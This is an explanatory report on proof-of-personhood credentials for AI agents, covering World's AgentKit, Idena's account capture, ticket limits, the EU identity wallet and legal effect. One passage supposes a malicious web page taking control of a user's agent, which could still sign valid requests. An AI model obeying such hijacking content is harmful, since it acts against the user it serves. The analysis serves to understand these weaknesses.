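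These defenses worked, but organizers then gained control of accounts by paying people to keep solving the puzzles and hand over their secret keys. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of Idena accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 percent. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

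Idena shows that a human can be present for a check and still have no control over the account afterward. Its example may overstate the danger for other systems, because Idena paid everyone who passed, typically $2 to $14 for about half an hour of work. A credential that pays nothing gives organizers less to collect. But if a credential gives access to concert tickets, organizers can resell the tickets even if the issuer pays nothing.

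Authorization requires a check tied to a specific act. If Ana passes a face check to log in and her agent then orders 100 mugs, the face check is no evidence that she wanted 100. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that Okta and Vercel are building tools with World to verify that a human approved certain actions by AI systems. DocuSign is testing World ID to check that a real human is behind a signature. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes banking tools that World introduced in October 2026, which combine checks for a live human with verification of AI agents.

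### World's AgentKit

World launched AgentKit in March 2026 to let verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The company had argued that humans need protection from bots, but Snow (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that it is now "helping bots borrow a person's humanity."

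The agent can use the key to a digital wallet instead of Ana's own secret. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains that a user first verifies herself at an Orb, then registers the wallet's address in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. The agent holds the wallet's key and, when it contacts a website, uses it to sign a message. The message includes the web address and soon expires, so others can't easily reuse it. The website checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

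The lookup then shows the website that a verified human has linked herself to this wallet. Exa, a search company that accepts AgentKit, says in its guide *What is AgentKit?* that the lookup also returns an anonymous number for the human, which all of her agents share. Exa gives each human 100 free requests a month on each of two services, however many agents she has.

Exa does not learn Ana's name, whether she is at her computer, or what she asked the agent to do. If a malicious web page took control of her agent, the agent could still sign a valid message. AgentKit therefore establishes that a person enrolled and delegated to the agent in general, but not that the person authorized a particular request.

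In June 2026 World opened AgentKit to more users and connected it to popular agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Unchained reports that World demonstrated the system with 500 hats, limited to one per verified human. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom used agents to claim all 500, and nobody could get a second hat by creating another agent. This is good evidence that the one-per-person limit works, but the test was easy because few people would recruit strangers to get a hat. Ticket brokers have recruited hundreds of people to get concert tickets.

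### Fifty agents and a two-ticket limit

Suppose a broker runs 50 agents and a ticket seller allows two tickets per person. The number of tickets the broker can buy depends on what the seller counts and whom the agents are registered to.

| Arrangement | What the seller counts | Most tickets the broker can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents with 50 ordinary accounts | 50 accounts | 100 |
| 50 agents registered to the broker | 1 human | 2 |
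| 50 agents registered to the broker through three issuers | 3 credentials | 6 |
| 50 agents registered to 50 people he has recruited | 50 humans | 100 |

In the second row, two agents buy one ticket each and the seller refuses the other 48. The six tickets in the third row, still far fewer than 100, result from the rule that a person can have one credential per issuer. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers because a single one would have too much power, and they accept that people will then hold a few credentials each.

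The fourth row shows the serious weakness. If the broker paid his recruits $14 each, the top of Idena's usual range, he would add $700 to the cost of 100 tickets, or $7 per ticket. That would barely reduce his profit on a popular concert.

The seller also cannot distinguish these 50 recruits from 50 fans who each sent an agent to buy their own tickets. Both groups are real, unique humans who stay within the limit, but they differ in whom they are buying for. The FTC investigated that difference when it accused Elite Events of using hired "pullers." A credential makes it much harder to invent customers, but finding recruited ones still takes evidence such as emails and payments.

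### One number for every website

AgentKit appears to offer less privacy than World ID. AgentLair (2026), which provides email for agents, looks up wallets in AgentBook, as Exa does. The result appears to depend on the wallet and not on the website checking it. If so, both services receive the same number for Ana and could combine their records about her.

Using separate agents for email and research would not help Ana, because all her agents lead to the same number. Neither service would learn her name from the number, but one email signed "Ana" with her address might be enough to link her to everything else done under it. Adler and colleagues require that websites be unable to link a person's activity by default, even if the websites cooperate. AgentKit could meet that requirement if the lookup produced a different number for each website.

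### Enrollment and regulators

According to the company, about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population. Axios puts the number in North America at about 1.1 million. An American ticket seller that required World ID would turn away almost all of its customers, so reserving some tickets for verified humans makes more sense for now. World offers artists a tool for doing that.

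Sign-ups are also an imperfect measure because World ID has three levels of verification. Biometric Update ranks a selfie check as the lowest, an official identity document as medium and an Orb scan as the highest. Each website chooses the level it requires, so someone "verified with World ID" may have passed only a selfie check. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World made the app available in those countries in October 2026, but that people still have to visit an Orb to get the highest level.

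Several authorities have ruled against World, mainly over how it collects biometric data:

- Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data temporarily in March 2024.
- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it in May 2024 to stop scanning faces and irises there, after finding the collection excessive.
- Bavaria's data protection authority, which led the EU investigation, ordered it in December 2024 to delete some of its data. World appealed.
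- Brazil's regulator barred it in January 2025 from paying people for iris scans, because payment could undermine free consent.
- Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

World's main reply is a technical one from Tools for Humanity, which says that no participant in the system keeps or can see users' personal data. If true, that reduces the risk of a leak, but it does not show that someone who needed the money consented freely. None of these decisions prohibited personhood credentials as such, and an issuer that used passports or tax numbers would avoid most of the objections about irises.

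### The EU's digital identity wallet

The European Union has instead built on legal identity. Its regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, dates from 2014. A 2024 amendment requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app where people can store official identity data and other documents.

The regulation defines "person identification data" as data that establish the identity of a natural person, a legal person, or "a natural person representing another natural person or a legal person." For a human, the mandatory data are family name, given name, date and place of birth, and nationality. For a company, they are its legal name and a unique identifier. These data show which human being Ana is, whereas World ID is designed to show only that she is human.

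The definition matters for AI agents because it limits who can act as a representative. The 2014 text covered only humans who represented companies. The amendment added humans who represent other humans, such as a daughter who manages her father's affairs. In both cases the representative must be a natural person, so Ana's agent cannot be her representative under this definition. The wallet must also present her data under her "sole control," which is hard to reconcile with an agent that uses the wallet at its own discretion.

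Another part of the regulation offers a way around this. Wallets can also hold electronic attestations of attributes, and an attribute can be a "right or permission" of a person "or of an object." A program might count as an object. If so, someone could issue an attestation that Ana's agent may spend up to €200 on a bicycle, without treating the agent as her representative. This attestation would be more useful to the seller than AgentKit's proof because it would include the limits of the agent's authority. It would also give a firmer legal basis to the European Commission's suggestion that agents use wallets to prove whom they represent.

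People can use pseudonyms with the wallet, and a website may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires identification. But the regulation does not limit each person to one pseudonym per website, so a seller could not enforce a two-ticket limit with pseudonyms alone. The seller could enforce it by asking for names, but buyers would then lose the anonymity that a personhood credential is meant to preserve.

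Member states have until December 24, 2026, to provide a wallet. Some already had national apps. Italy's has let people store a driving license and health card since late 2024. Germany announced in 2025 that it planned to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027, just after the deadline. Banks and many other businesses that must verify customers securely have until December 2027 to accept wallets.

### Standards that identify the agent

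Engineers are also writing standards that let websites recognize agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical rules, has a working group on this called Web Bot Auth. In the approach under discussion, the company that operates an agent publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website can then confirm that a request came from that company's agent.

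This would address Amazon's complaint that it could not tell when Perplexity's Assistant was active, if Perplexity chose to sign. It would not help a seller enforce a two-ticket limit, because one company's key can cover millions of users. The signature does not show whether a human asked for the purchase. The pseudonymous user tags that Chan suggests would help only if the website trusted the operator not to give one broker 50 tags.

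By contrast, AgentKit lets a website count the humans but does not show who built the agent or whether it is safe. A careful seller might want both kinds of proof, but neither would satisfy the European Commission's guideline that an agent disclose its principal if the guideline requires a name.

A new World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group began work on agent identity in April 2026, according to W3C's *Call for Participation in Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group* (2026). W3C sets standards for the web, but reports from its community groups are not official W3C standards.

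### Exclusion, privacy and the power of issuers

Any credential that websites come to expect will shut out people who cannot get one. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Credentials based on government documents would exclude many of them. An issuer that did not require documents might reach some of these people, but World's highest level requires a smartphone and a trip to an Orb.

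The usual reply is that verification can remain optional. Browserbase never rejects a paying agent that lacks a valid proof, but gives it a standard browser instead of one that bot-detection companies recognize. Exa charges unverified agents for requests that verified humans get free. The EU goes further and requires that people who do not use a wallet not be disadvantaged in access to services.

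Outside the EU wallet, using a credential may not stay voluntary. Adler and colleagues argue that once honest users start verifying their agents, people will suspect users who don't. They present this as an advantage, since the system would work without compulsion. But people who cannot obtain a credential would be suspected unfairly and face pressure much like a requirement.

Personhood credentials also raise privacy concerns. Even if the cryptography is sound, people may fear that a government will connect their posts to their faces, and say less as a result. Websites can also track visitors by other means, such as details of their browsers. Supporters answer that the realistic alternative may be worse, because if bots overwhelm ordinary websites, many will demand a passport or driver's license, which reveals far more than proof of being human. That is a good reason to prefer personhood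 credentials when a website needs a check, but it doesn't justify adding checks where none is needed.

Biometric systems carry a further risk because people can't replace their irises. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that an attacker who obtained someone's iris data and could fool an Orb might be able to reissue that person's World ID. They quote the project's own white paper, which said that determined attackers might deceive or compromise an Orb.

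An issuer could also abuse its position by refusing to enroll dissidents or by creating credentials for people who do not exist, which websites could not tell from real ones. A hostile government could keep an issuer's equipment out of the country. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, public software and several competing issuers. Competition lets users switch issuers, but only if websites accept more than one. Each additional issuer a website accepts also lets one person use another credential there, so a ticket broker could buy a few more tickets.

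*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this dependence by combining official credentials with ones that people issue to each other based on real relationships. An issuer that invented people would then also have to fake the relationships behind their endorsements. But newcomers and isolated people might find it hard to collect such endorsements.

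### Legal effect

No statute appears to give a personhood credential legal effect of its own. No law presumes that a message sent with a valid credential came from a human, or that the credential's holder agreed to what an agent did with it.

EU law comes closest, though it covers signatures rather than personhood. Under eIDAS, a qualified electronic signature, which users can create with the wallet, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can be a "signatory," while a company creates an electronic "seal." The signatory must be able to keep the means of signing under her sole control. If Ana let her agent sign a contract with her wallet, the signature would look valid to the seller, but she might argue that she hadn't signed it herself. A court would have good reason to resist that argument because she gave the agent control voluntarily.

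Under eIDAS, a court may not reject an electronic attestation as evidence solely because it is electronic. Being human is arguably a "characteristic" of a natural person, so a personhood credential could qualify as an attestation. A court could then consider the credential as evidence, but its status as an attestation would not determine how much it proved.

In the United States, a credential could matter indirectly under two existing laws. UETA lets a party show that an electronic record was someone's act by proving that a security procedure was effective. A log showing that Ana passed a face check and approved "2 tickets, $180" would be strong evidence. An AgentKit signature would be weaker evidence, because it shows only that an agent linked to some verified human sent the order. Under the BOTS Act, a seller could use a credential check to enforce a posted ticket limit, and a broker who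 got around the check could face penalties.

A credential is less useful to someone who wants to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding a principal liable for an agent's harm requires identifying the principal, which a personhood credential alone does not allow. A website can suspend Ana's credential and keep her from returning, but if she refused to pay the $200 for the bicycle, the seller would still need her name to sue her.
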